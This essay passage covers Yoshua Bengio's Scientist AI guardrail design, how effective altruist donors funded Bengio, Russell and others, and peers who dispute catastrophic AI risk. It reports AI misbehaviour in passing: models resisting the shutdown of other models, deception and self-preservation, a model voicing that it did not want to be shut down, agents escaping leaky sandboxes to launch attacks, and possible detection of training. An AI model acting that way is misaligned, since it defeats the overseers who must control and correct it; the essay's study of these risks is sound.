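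The design combines a world model, which generates theories that might explain the data, with an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by their probability. Suppose one theory has a 90 per cent probability and implies that an action is harmless, while a rival with a 10 per cent probability implies a 50 per cent chance of disaster. The system would report a 5 per cent risk (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5), whereas a system that used only the most probable theory would report zero.

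Bengio hopes scientists will use such a system for research, including research on how to build more capable AI safely. Its most immediate use would be as a guardrail. Before an AI agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if it exceeded a limit society had chosen.

Two features are supposed to keep goals out of the predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the first contextualisation. Like Russell, Bengio suspects that ordinary language models pick up human drives from the text they learn to imitate. He told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that models had disobeyed instructions to stop other models from being shut down, which is hard to explain as reward-seeking but is something people might do.

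Contextualisation would change the training text so that "the earth is flat" becomes "this author wrote that the earth is flat". The system has to explain why the author wrote it, which includes estimating the probability that the earth is flat. It learns the separate form for statements about the world from a small set of mathematical proofs, program outputs and measurements. Users can then ask the system what is true instead of what a person would say.

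The other feature is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. An oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts might lie to get more computing power, or prefer a world without people because it would be easier to predict. Scientist AI would learn only to explain a fixed set of past data. It could still predict what would happen if people acted on its answer, just as a climate model can make predictions without having a goal.

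The 2026 paper turns this into a theorem:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that perform equally well in training, before training has favoured any of them. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards such coordination.

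The inequality follows almost directly from its definitions, so nearly all the safety depends on whether those two arguments hold in a real network. If training happened to favour an internal process that seeks goals, *C* could be large. The paper also excludes misuse, isolated honest mistakes and agents built on top of the predictor.

### What exists in late 2026

Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea. LawZero (2025) said it was responding to evidence of deception and self-preservation in leading models. Its backers include Coefficient Giving, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany promised up to $300 million (Fortin, 2026, *ALL IN 2026*).

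LawZero has mostly published theory so far. The 2026 paper specifies what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the paper as a formal case that depends on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. LawZero has also run experiments on existing models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during one sentence and asked them which sentence it was, and the models often answered perfectly. LawZero suggests that models might use such signals to tell when they are in training. This is a useful warning about ordinary models, but the experiments didn't test Scientist AI.

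In April 2026 Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero planned to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also planned to continue training a larger existing model with the new objective, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. The comparison is difficult, since LawZero had found that most freely downloadable models do worse on standard tests after a little further training of any kind, probably because their makers had fitted them too closely to those tests. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero expects to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

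### Objections to the plan

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reminded him of critics' earlier objection that an oracle would be too easy to turn into an agent. Bengio now intends to do this himself, because companies want agents. His agent would use the predictor to find which action is likely to achieve the user's goal safely. The same network would choose actions and check them, and developers would train it not to exploit questions on which the check is unreliable. This might work, but the theorem does not cover it, so the agent currently has the least support of any version, although it has the largest market.

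Wiblin also asked whether a system that learned its certain facts from mathematics and computing would make good judgements about psychology or politics. Bengio replied that the likely failure would be too little confidence. The system would give middling probabilities and the guardrail would block more actions, which would be annoying but fairly safe. But a system can also be confidently wrong on unfamiliar subjects, and the 2026 paper treats successful generalisation as an assumption that needs testing.

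Another problem is that the system might know something it never expresses in words, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge is "not fully resolved". They argue that a system that was secretly scheming would still have to distort many safety answers, which training penalises. A September 2026 paper proposes supplementing the predictor with other, partly independent controls (*AI Safety* (2026)). This seems wise, since a guardrail with an undetected flaw would repeatedly approve the wrong actions.

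The objection about time may be the hardest to answer. Wiblin summarises critics as saying that leading models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Bengio concedes that a full version would need about as much computing power as the best commercial models, more than LawZero could afford alone.

Wiblin then made an argument from expected loss. If patching current models could cut the chance of disaster from 50 to 10 per cent, that would be worth four times as much as cutting it from 10 per cent to zero, even if only Scientist AI could do the latter. Bengio joked that "in the logarithm domain, it's infinitely better", then said that people should try both. His answer is reasonable while Scientist AI costs a tiny fraction of what companies spend, but it would be less convincing if the two approaches were competing for the same researchers.

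In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin", and admitted that few others who work on catastrophic risk shared it. By April he thought that a small group using AI to seize power was probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, because he now saw a way to prevent the latter. Developers would still have to adopt that method for it to work. In September, after AI agents had escaped their limits and launched cyberattacks, he said that humanity was "losing control" of the technology and needed safeguards like those for nuclear arms (BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026)).

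## Who organised and paid for the scientists' public work

In July 2017 Coefficient Giving, an effective altruist funder then called Open Philanthropy, awarded $2.4 million over four years to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (now Mila), which Bengio founded. Of that, $1.6 million was for him and his co-investigators. Bengio did not mention this funding in his 2023 essay, though it bears on his independence. He wrote that before ChatGPT he had thought it good that "some people studied AI safety" while he carried on with his own research, but his group had been among those people.

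This is the clearest case of the movement funding one of the three scientists before he became alarmed. Russell received his grants after he was already worried, and there is no sign that Hinton received any.

### Bengio's first safety grant

Bengio told Open Philanthropy that he could usefully spend $400,000 a year on safety research, and it gave him that amount for four years, according to its *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017). Its staff found "significant overlap" between his views on AI safety and theirs, though some of their technical advisers had reservations about his research plan. They left him free to change projects. Many talented researchers passed through his lab, and Open Philanthropy hoped that his students would talk to its advisers and other grantees. It planned to spend several days in Montreal, speak with Bengio every year, and decide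 in 2020 whether to renew the grant. It would probably stop funding him if he spent half or more of the money on work it found unpromising.

A funder that can withdraw its money has some influence over what a lab studies, but Bengio did not need this money much. Coefficient Giving thought the institute "already fairly well-funded", and *Google Is Stepping Up Its Giving for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that Google had announced $3.36 million for a team there eight months earlier. Bengio had little reason to adopt a belief for $400,000 a year, and even less to announce it more than a year after the four-year grant ended.

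The grant is more useful as evidence of whom Bengio was talking to. In the online forum discussion *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one member recalled that Bengio had been "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" three years earlier, and thought that a Future of Life Institute conference in 2017 had changed his mind. Another said that David Krueger, one of Bengio's students, ran AI safety meetups at MILA and had played a significant part in getting Bengio interested. A third knew Krueger as someone who worked with 80,000 Hours to help people enter the field.

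These are passing remarks on a forum, and nobody there offered proof. But the commenters wrote them six years before anyone had a reason to argue about where Bengio's fear came from, which is an advantage over later recollections. The remarks also fit the funder's account, since its staff had met Bengio and several of his students while visiting machine learning researchers.

So Bengio was probably interested in AI safety by 2017, two years before he read Russell's book, and people close to effective altruism probably contributed to that interest. This doesn't mean he was alarmed. Many academics hold grants to study problems that don't worry them, and he kept spending most of his effort on reasoning. The essay is still credible about what changed in 2023, but less reliable about how much he had heard before then.

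Open Philanthropy also gave Mila $2 million over two years for safety research. In a separate grant, it paid about $238,000 for work with Bostrom's institute at Oxford on whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration. Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI, handled that grant for Open Philanthropy.

Bengio thanks 15 people at the end of the 2023 essay without specifying what each of them did. They include the AI safety researchers Krueger and Sören Mindermann, and colleagues such as Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano. By August 2023, then, he had talked about his change of mind with people from the safety field, among others, but he had signed the pause letter five months earlier.

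### Russell's centre at Berkeley

Russell had been worried about AI risk for about three years when Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch his Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. This concern was a large part of the reason for the grant. Open Philanthropy wrote that he seemed "more focused on reducing potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence" than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. It also valued his reputation in the field and his skill at explaining things. Conn's *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (August 2016) congratulated him on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and described him as an increasingly strong advocate of safety research.

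Coefficient Giving's funding probably made Russell's centre possible, though it was not the source of his opinion. At the time he had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, and $280,000 from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, even though he campaigned against autonomous weapons. He had already committed most of this money or soon would. Coefficient Giving understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new funding, and it knew of no other donor likely to provide it soon.

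Russell's one other possible source of money was the National Science Foundation, the main American public funder of basic science, where he had applied for a grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. That is $0.7 million to $1 million a year, compared with $1.1 million a year from Coefficient Giving, so a public grant could have paid for a centre of nearly the same size. But competition was stiff and a decision was many months away. Russell thought the centre could eventually spend about $7 million a year, far more than either grant would provide.

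This account comes from the donor, which had a reason to think its gift was decisive, though Berkeley staff reviewed the account before publication. It seems broadly right. Without the grant, Russell would still have had the same beliefs, some students, about $2 million from other sources and perhaps a public grant later. The centre also brought in people who had not been part of the movement. One of its first collaborators was Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 AAAI panel that saw no urgency.

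Coefficient Giving then gave the centre $200,000 for graduate students and junior researchers in November 2019, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. In January 2021 it granted $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. With its earlier grant, these come to about $17.7 million. Brownell adds that Effective Altruism Funds, a pool of donations run from within the movement, also gave to the centre.

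Russell's advisory roles are harder to date. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute that studies threats to human survival, announced Russell and the philosopher Peter Singer, whom it called "a leading figure in Effective Altruism", as new members of its advisory board in the same notice. Russell was on that board by 6 May 2014, when the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) reported that he, Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark had joined the physicist Frank Wilczek in calling for more research on the risks of AI.

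Russell dates his worry to 2013 at the latest, at most about a year from his first known post at an institute of this kind, and the two may overlap. Institutes usually invite advisers whose views they already know, which suggests that the worry came first. But he could easily have been discussing the subject with the same people before they offered him a post.

Russell took other posts too. MIRI's *Our Team* names him among its advisers, and an encyclopedia entry, *Future of Life Institute*, lists him on that institute's 14-member scientific advisory board, with Elon Musk and the actor Morgan Freeman. The institute was founded in May 2014, so he took at least that role after he had changed his mind. These posts don't make him a member of the effective altruism movement, but they do mean that he has been in regular contact with people in or near it for most of the past decade.

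### Hinton's hosts and sponsors

Hinton had far fewer known ties before 2023, amounting to his 2015 conversation with Bostrom and whatever he read. The Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023) lists three hosts for his Cambridge lecture of 25 May 2023: the centre on whose board Russell and Singer had sat, the Centre for the Future of Intelligence itself, and the university's engineering department. The invitation introduced Hinton as someone who had left Google over the risks of AI, so the hosts were giving him an audience for a view he had announced weeks before.

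The money and ideas behind Hinton's later public work came from different places. He co-founded the AI Safety Foundation, a Canadian charity that puts on the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto. According to the foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, the insurer Manulife presented the 2026 series, the telephone company TELUS sponsored an evening, and the Global Risk Institute, a Toronto body that works on financial risk, was a founding partner. None of the three has any obvious connection with effective altruism. Manulife and TELUS got some stage time in return, with Manulife's chief AI officer and a TELUS director on the second night's panel.

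Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, lectured on all three nights. Hinton sits on the nominating committee with Beth Barnes, Roger Grosse and Shane Legg. Barnes runs METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and began as part of Christiano's organisation. Grosse is at the University of Toronto, and Legg co-founded DeepMind. Christiano comes from effective altruist circles, but an insurance company, not effective altruists, paid for Canadians to hear his views.

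### LawZero's donors

Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, began with money from people who had long worried about AI. At its launch in June 2025, it named its start-up donors as the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn (who co-founded Skype and the institute), Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It raised nearly $30 million in total.

The Decoder was too loose in describing many of these donors as part of the effective altruism movement. Coefficient Giving clearly belongs to it, but the Future of Life Institute denies any affiliation and Schmidt Sciences is outside it. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation passes on money for a large number of private donors, so its being listed shows little about who gave. Fortune (2026) more accurately called Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute "existential-risk funders", since they share a cause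 but not necessarily a philosophy.

Later funding came from other sources. In August 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms. It did not disclose the amount, but Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* that LawZero's total funding had passed US$35 million. The British government's AI Security Institute selected Scientist AI from more than 800 applications as one of 60 projects to fund.

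In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). At recent exchange rates that is more than US$200 million, or roughly six times what LawZero had reported raising by August 2025. The money will pay for a Berlin office and for computing power in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026). The two governments have aims besides safety. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, praised the project for strengthening "sovereign AI capacity". LawZero has said it is a non-profit partly to insulate itself from government pressure, which will be harder when governments are its largest backers.

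### The ties in order

The table lists the main links alongside the date each scientist became concerned: 2013 for Russell, early 2023 for Bengio and spring 2023 for Hinton. "None" means that the money or host came from outside effective altruism.

| Scientist | Date | Money, host or role | Tie to EA | Before or after concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | 2010 | His textbook discusses Yudkowsky's ideas | Exposure | Before |
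| Russell | By May 2014 | Adviser, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Contact | After, or about the same time |
| Russell | After May 2014 | Adviser, Future of Life Institute | Contact, disputed | After |
| Russell | Start unknown | Adviser, MIRI | Contact | Unclear |
| Russell | By 2016 | $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute | Funding, disputed | After |
| Russell | By 2016 | $1.5 million from Leverhulme, $280,000 from DARPA | None | Probably after |
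| Russell | 2016, 2019, 2021 | $17.7 million from Coefficient Giving | Funding | After |
| Bengio | November 2016 | $3.36 million from Google for a team at his institute | None | Before |
| Bengio | By 2017 | Krueger's influence; Future of Life Institute conference (forum reports) | Contact | Before |
| Bengio | July 2017 | $1.6 million from Coefficient Giving | Funding | Before |
| Bengio | 2019 | Reads Russell's book | Exposure | Before |
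| Bengio | August 2023 | Thanks Krueger and Mindermann | Contact | After |
| Bengio | June 2025 | Nearly $30 million for LawZero | Funding, in part | After |
| Bengio | August 2025 | Gates Foundation | None | After |
| Bengio | September 2026 | Up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany | None | After |
| Hinton | 2015 | Conversation with Bostrom | Exposure | Before |
| Hinton | May 2023 | Cambridge lecture, three university hosts | Contact, weak | After |
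| Hinton | November 2026 | Christiano gives the Hinton Lectures | Contact | After |
| Hinton | November 2026 | Manulife, TELUS, Global Risk Institute | None | After |

None of the links is graded as membership. Every scientist has at least one link in the "before" rows, but only Bengio has a grant. The other links in those rows are books, conversations and a conference.

Effective altruist money may have indirectly helped prepare Bengio to take catastrophic AI risk seriously, by helping Russell to write *Human Compatible*. Coefficient Giving began funding Russell's centre in 2016, and Bengio read the book before its publication in 2019. However, Russell held its main ideas before the grant, and he was an established author who could have written it without a centre.

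### Four joint statements

Most people know the scientists' views from documents that somebody else organised. Four of them matter most.

| Statement | Organiser | Known donors to the organiser | Signers | Of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Musk, Vitalik Buterin; Coefficient Giving until 2020 | More than 30,000, from AI researchers to the general public | Bengio, Russell |
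| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Coefficient Giving | Several hundred, mainly AI scientists, other academics and company leaders | All |
| Paper in *Science*, May 2024 | The authors | No sponsoring organisation | 25 authors, mostly academics | All |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | As for the pause letter | More than 100,000, including politicians and celebrities | All |

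The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter, a call for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute has worked with AI researchers for longer than it has run policy campaigns. According to its *Our history*, it held a conference for leading AI builders in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and started a programme of safety grants that year with $10 million from Musk.

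A signature on the pause letter proves little by itself, as Ramón Brena's reasons for signing showed, but Bengio did more than sign. Sutton told Brownell that Bengio had asked him to sign too, and that he refused. Trying to recruit a fellow pioneer of the field suggests that Bengio was not merely lending his name to another group's campaign. Hinton, who was still at Google, did not sign.

The extinction statement is better evidence of belief, since signatories had only one sentence to agree with. The organisers also worked together on it. The Center for AI Safety published it, and Tegmark's institute, which had not written it, emailed its own network to collect names. In the email, the institute called the statement essential to "mainstream and legitimize debate about AI's most severe risks". Critics can fairly call that a campaign. But the campaigners needed Hinton and Bengio, whose names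 were in the email's subject line, much more than the two scientists needed them, because both could already get newspaper interviews easily.

Company leaders signed too, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives of OpenAI. Amir Hajian, who worked on data science at a Toronto AI firm, told Brownell that this looked like "a way for Big Tech to build a moat around itself", because strict safety rules cost small companies more than large ones. That may be a reason to discount the executives' signatures, but it hardly applies to Hinton, who had just left his company, or to Bengio and Russell, who worked at universities.

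The paper in *Science* began in October 2023 as an open letter, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", which warned that a malevolent superintelligence might take control of financial systems, armies and supply chains. The published version appeared the following year. Neurotree's *Stuart J. Russell*, a list of publications, credits it to Bengio, Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others. It is the firmest public commitment of the four, because authors have to answer for an argument in a way that signers of a petition do not. Two of the co-authors, Krueger and Mindermann, had ties to the safety field. But scientists normally raise an alarm by publishing in a journal, and this paper needed no campaign budget.

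The 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Its signers ranged from Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, to Prince Harry, so signing it doesn't imply a common philosophy. Hinton's signature does show that his position on policy had shifted somewhat, because in 2023 he saw no chance of even a pause.

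All four documents came after the scientists had changed their minds, or in Bengio's case while he was changing his, so they cannot have started the three men's concern, though they may have influenced other people's.

### The dispute over manufactured concern

Brownell's investigation sets out the critics' case most fully. The same donor had funded the organisers of both 2023 letters and was also paying the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate and in government departments. Most of the organisations behind Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 had links to effective altruism, and by then Bengio had the job of chairing an international study of AI risks. Sutton was "extremely disappointed" in his two old colleagues for helping. A politician who heard worries about AI from a scientist, an adviser and a charity might not have realised that one funder had supported all three.

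The reply to the critics is that the funders backed people who were already convinced. Russell is the best example, since Coefficient Giving picked him largely because of what he already thought. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, a lesser-known Canadian, was also convinced years before anyone paid him. A former climate campaigner, he began reading books in 2015 that persuaded him AI was the bigger problem. In 2022 he received two grants, totalling US$104,000, from a fund linked to effective altruism, which helped him start a group that lobbies for AI safety in Ottawa. But one of the books was a collection that Bostrom co-edited, with an essay by Yudkowsky, so his case supports the critics if their complaint is about ideas rather than money.

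"Manufactured" can mean that money caused the scientists' belief. This is very unlikely for Hinton, who took none, and for Russell, who was paid only after he had formed the belief. It is possible in theory for Bengio, but that would require a modest grant to a rich lab to have no visible effect for more than five years and then change his mind within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The models themselves are a much simpler explanation for his change of mind.

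The charge can also mean that money won a minority view more attention than it would otherwise have had. The critics are mostly right about this, and the funder's own reasoning supports them. Coefficient Giving backed Russell's centre so that more researchers would learn about AI safety and work on it, and so that the subject would become an established part of mainstream AI. It chose a scientist whose view it shared and gave him the means to train others. Nobody was giving comparable support to Sutton's opinion that the fear is groundless. Choosing whom to support can skew a debate even when the funder is entirely honest.

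It is hard to say how far money tilted the public debate, because the other side had funding too. Google gave more to the Montreal institute in 2016 than Coefficient Giving did in 2017. AI companies also employed many of the field's best researchers, and Hinton's remark about self-censorship suggests that working there discouraged them from voicing their fears in public. Campaigners' money bought limited public enthusiasm. About 20 people came when L'Allié spoke at a safety rally on Parliament Hill in October 2023. He gave the open letters a large share of the credit for making the subject respectable, and those letters were effective because of the standing of the scientists who signed them.

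Grant records cannot rule out exposure to the movement's arguments. Russell had encountered them about three years before he became alarmed, Bengio nearly six and Hinton about eight. Those delays show that hearing the arguments was not enough to persuade them, and Sutton's continued disagreement supports this. But a person can ignore an argument for years and then return to it when the evidence changes. Bengio's reading in 2023 is an example, and the movement had helped to pay for much of the work he read.

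The money that Canada and Germany promised in 2026 is clearly independent of effective altruist donors, and it means that Bengio no longer depends on them. But the promise followed three years of open letters, summits and official reports, many of them organised by people whom those donors had supported. It also came within weeks of AI agents escaping their limits and of warnings from researchers inside the leading companies. Those events alone might have been enough for Bengio to get government backing in 2026, though he would have had a harder time getting it in 2023.

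## How widely other AI researchers share the concern

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, with Hinton and Bengio. He helped to develop the same methods and has watched the same progress, but he thinks they are wrong about catastrophic risk. His disagreement suggests that the results alone don't alarm every competent scientist. If so, the history of the concern depended more on who happened to be alarmed and who helped them to be heard.

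### Peers who disagree

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and now has his own company, AMI Labs. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he was just as calm about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and got out because their sandboxes, the closed environments in which engineers test software, were leaky.

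Russell could accept most of that, since he has long warned about machines that do exactly what people asked. He and LeCun disagree mainly about containment. LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable", and any particular leak probably is. But this one happened even though OpenAI had strong reasons to prevent it, and a sandbox has to contain agents that keep getting better at finding leaks.

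LeCun also said in Seoul on 12 October that current AI is not smart enough to control people and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces what people already know (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He expects AI to improve gradually in many separate fields, so he thinks no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over. He thinks developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft.

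LeCun's two exceptions, mathematics and software, are awkward for his argument because they are the skills an AI system would need to improve other AI systems or break out of a sandbox. His argument from gradual progress is better, since gradual progress lets people learn from small failures. Aircraft became safe that way, after investigators had studied many crashes. But Hinton and Bengio fear a failure that nobody could investigate afterward, and LeCun's comparison with aircraft holds only if that doesn't happen.

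Andrew Ng, who helped to start Google Brain and sat on the 2009 AAAI panel, mainly argues that the industry stokes fear to win publicity and shape regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). In December 2023, he told a US Senate forum that large companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He thought the same thing was happening again in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that reached 150 million views.

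Constantin found people imitating one another and no sign of coordination. Resigning and accusing an employer of gambling with lives would also be an odd way to advertise that employer. Ng may well be right about some company lobbying, but a company can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one, so we can't infer from its motives whether this danger is real.

Ng also estimated the risk in 2023, at about one in 10 million over a century. His figure is as rough as Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent, but it requires much more confidence. Someone who gives Hinton's argument a 1 per cent chance of being sound, and thinks a sound version implies only a one-in-1,000 risk of extinction, would still estimate the risk at one in 100,000, which is 100 times Ng's figure.

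Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has studied AI and human thought for four decades. Speaking to Riley (2026) in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she objects to prominent people calling AI systems sentient, devious and scheming, and to politicians making policy on that basis. She doubts that language models yet have the "world models" that people use to cope with unfamiliar situations. She also thinks science fiction has primed everyone to take extreme scenarios too seriously.

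Mitchell's complaint about language is fair, but it does not answer the main argument, because Wiener's war-game machine was dangerous even without feelings or intentions. Her own worry is closer to loss of control than it first appears. She cites Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who warned in the 1960s and 1970s that people would trust these systems too much and hand over control to them. In her version, people give control away because they misjudge the machine, which can happen even if the machine is not clever.

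Richard Sutton is the most surprising of the dissenters, because he expects AI to end up in charge. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-part argument:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

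Sutton concludes that "succession" to AI or AI-enhanced people is inevitable. The fourth step of his argument is almost the same as Hinton's claim that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, but the two men disagree about whether succession would be bad. Sutton told Patel that people could choose to see AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them, that humanity's record is poor, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist on how the future must go. He did want any change to be voluntary.

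Patel pointed out that a future generation of Nazis would be human too, and nobody would be content to hand them power. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments. That is true, but it is a reason to seek more control over dangerous things rather than give up the little people have. The claim that the outcome is "inevitable" also depends heavily on the first step of the argument. Countries that disagree about much else have agreed to ban particular weapons, so they might restrict one technology without agreeing on how the world should run.

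Sutton also expects a problem with the copying that worries Hinton. A machine that sends out copies of itself to learn, then absorbs what they bring back, could absorb hidden goals or viruses along with the knowledge. This problem applies more to copies that have learned separately for a long time than to copies that average their changes at every step of training. If Sutton is right, it would slow the growth of such systems but would do little to make them easier for people to control.

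In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that language models supply about a quarter of intelligence and are not real learners, because their weights never change once people start using them. His new company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Even so, he told an audience in Shanghai in July 2026 that there was a 10 per cent chance of understanding intelligence at a deep level by 2030, and a 50 per cent chance by 2040 (金, 2026, *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*).

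Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who taught at Berkeley alongside Russell, disputes that researchers are worried. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term. He said the people who fear it are naive 25-year-olds at AI companies, many with a background in philosophy or the humanities, who do no real engineering. This might describe some of the people around the companies, but it doesn't describe Hinton, who was 75 when he left Google.

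All five have debated the case for concern for years, so the arguments and technical results are not enough to persuade an expert. Some also dislike the people who make the case. LeCun calls effective altruism "super toxic" and says that many people in AI safety have an agenda. The movement may have put some scientists off an idea they might have considered if it had come only from colleagues. The effect on LeCun was probably small, since his objections are mostly technical.

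### Hofstadter and Grosse

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who supervised Mitchell's doctoral work, came to the opposite view. In his best-known book, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which is about minds and self-reference, he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and would sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997, when it beat the world champion by using extensive search, without general intelligence.

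Mitchell's 2019 book on AI opens with Hofstadter telling a room of Google engineers in 2014 that their work terrified him. He feared that a few simple tricks might reproduce things he thought profound, such as Chopin's music, and so make human minds look shallow. He was not afraid that machines would take over. In 2022 he was still publishing silly answers from GPT-3 to show how little it understood.

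By July 2023 he was saying on a podcast that his core beliefs were collapsing, and that AI might soon be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He was shocked partly because he had long believed that thought depends on loops, in which a system perceives its own activity, whereas a language model produces each word in a single pass through its layers. Hinton and Bengio came to their concern in a similar way, as each also had a theory of what intelligence required and saw the models get further than it allowed.

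Hofstadter is not known to have taken money from effective altruism or held a post in it. He had certainly met the idea that robots might replace humanity, because he organised a debate on it at Stanford in 2000, with Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec on the panel. His fear is vaguer than Bengio's, and concerns people becoming insignificant as much as losing control. His case is good evidence that recent AI could frighten a distinguished scientist without the movement's help, but weaker evidence that such a scientist would come to see the danger as the movement does.

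Roger Grosse, the University of Toronto computer scientist on the Hinton Lectures committee, is a generation younger. He signed the 2023 extinction statement and has also worked at Anthropic. In 2023 he and colleagues there published a way to estimate which training documents most influence a model's answer, by calculating how the answer would change if a document had counted for slightly more in training. For a large model's answer that it did not want to be shut down, the most influential documents included stories about machines with a will to survive, while for a much smaller model they were texts that merely shared a few words with the answer.

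That result somewhat supports Russell's recent claim that models pick up a survival instinct from human writing. Grosse's case is weak evidence that researchers reach this concern independently of effective altruism, because Anthropic's founders and early staff had many links to the movement and he would have heard its arguments from colleagues every week.

### Sutskever and the safety team at OpenAI

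Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student, shared the concern while helping to run a company. In 2012 he co-wrote the paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, where he led research.

Sutskever was already thinking about dangerous AI in January 2016, when someone sent Elon Musk a post by Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with effective altruists, which asked whether it was wise to share AI openly. Sutskever replied that if AI advanced very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help unscrupulous people. In film footage from the next few years, he compared the future to the way people treat animals, saying that we don't hate them but don't ask their permission before we build a motorway.

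So he was already worried, and had some exposure to the movement's circle, years before ChatGPT. Some of his colleagues had stronger ties to the movement. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked on safety at OpenAI before they left. Karnofsky, who ran Coefficient Giving, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, as Forlini notes. Later board members included Helen Toner, who had worked for the same funder, and Tasha McCauley, who helped govern a group of effective altruist charities.

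In July 2023 Sutskever and Jan Leike announced a "superalignment" team and gave themselves four years to find out how to control AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI promised them a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. Leike had earlier worked at Bostrom's Oxford institute, and one recruit, Leopold Aschenbrenner, came from an effective altruist grant-maker.

The team's best-known experiment used a weak model in place of a human supervisor. A model at about the level of GPT-2 labelled examples, sometimes wrongly, and the researchers trained GPT-4 on those labels. If GPT-4 had only copied the labels, it would have performed no better than GPT-2. With a training method that reinforced its own confident answers, it reached a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was encouraging, though a strong model with aims of its own would be harder to supervise than one that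 just learns from bad labels.

In November 2023 Sutskever joined three other directors in dismissing Sam Altman, the chief executive, then changed sides within days. In sworn testimony two years later, he described a long memo he had written for the board about Altman's honesty and management. The dismissal is therefore poor evidence of what Sutskever's concern about AI led him to do, although many people saw it as a revolt over safety.

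Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up their team less than a year into its four-year plan. Sutskever responded to the danger by founding Safe Superintelligence to try to build superintelligence more carefully himself. The company had raised $3 billion by late 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

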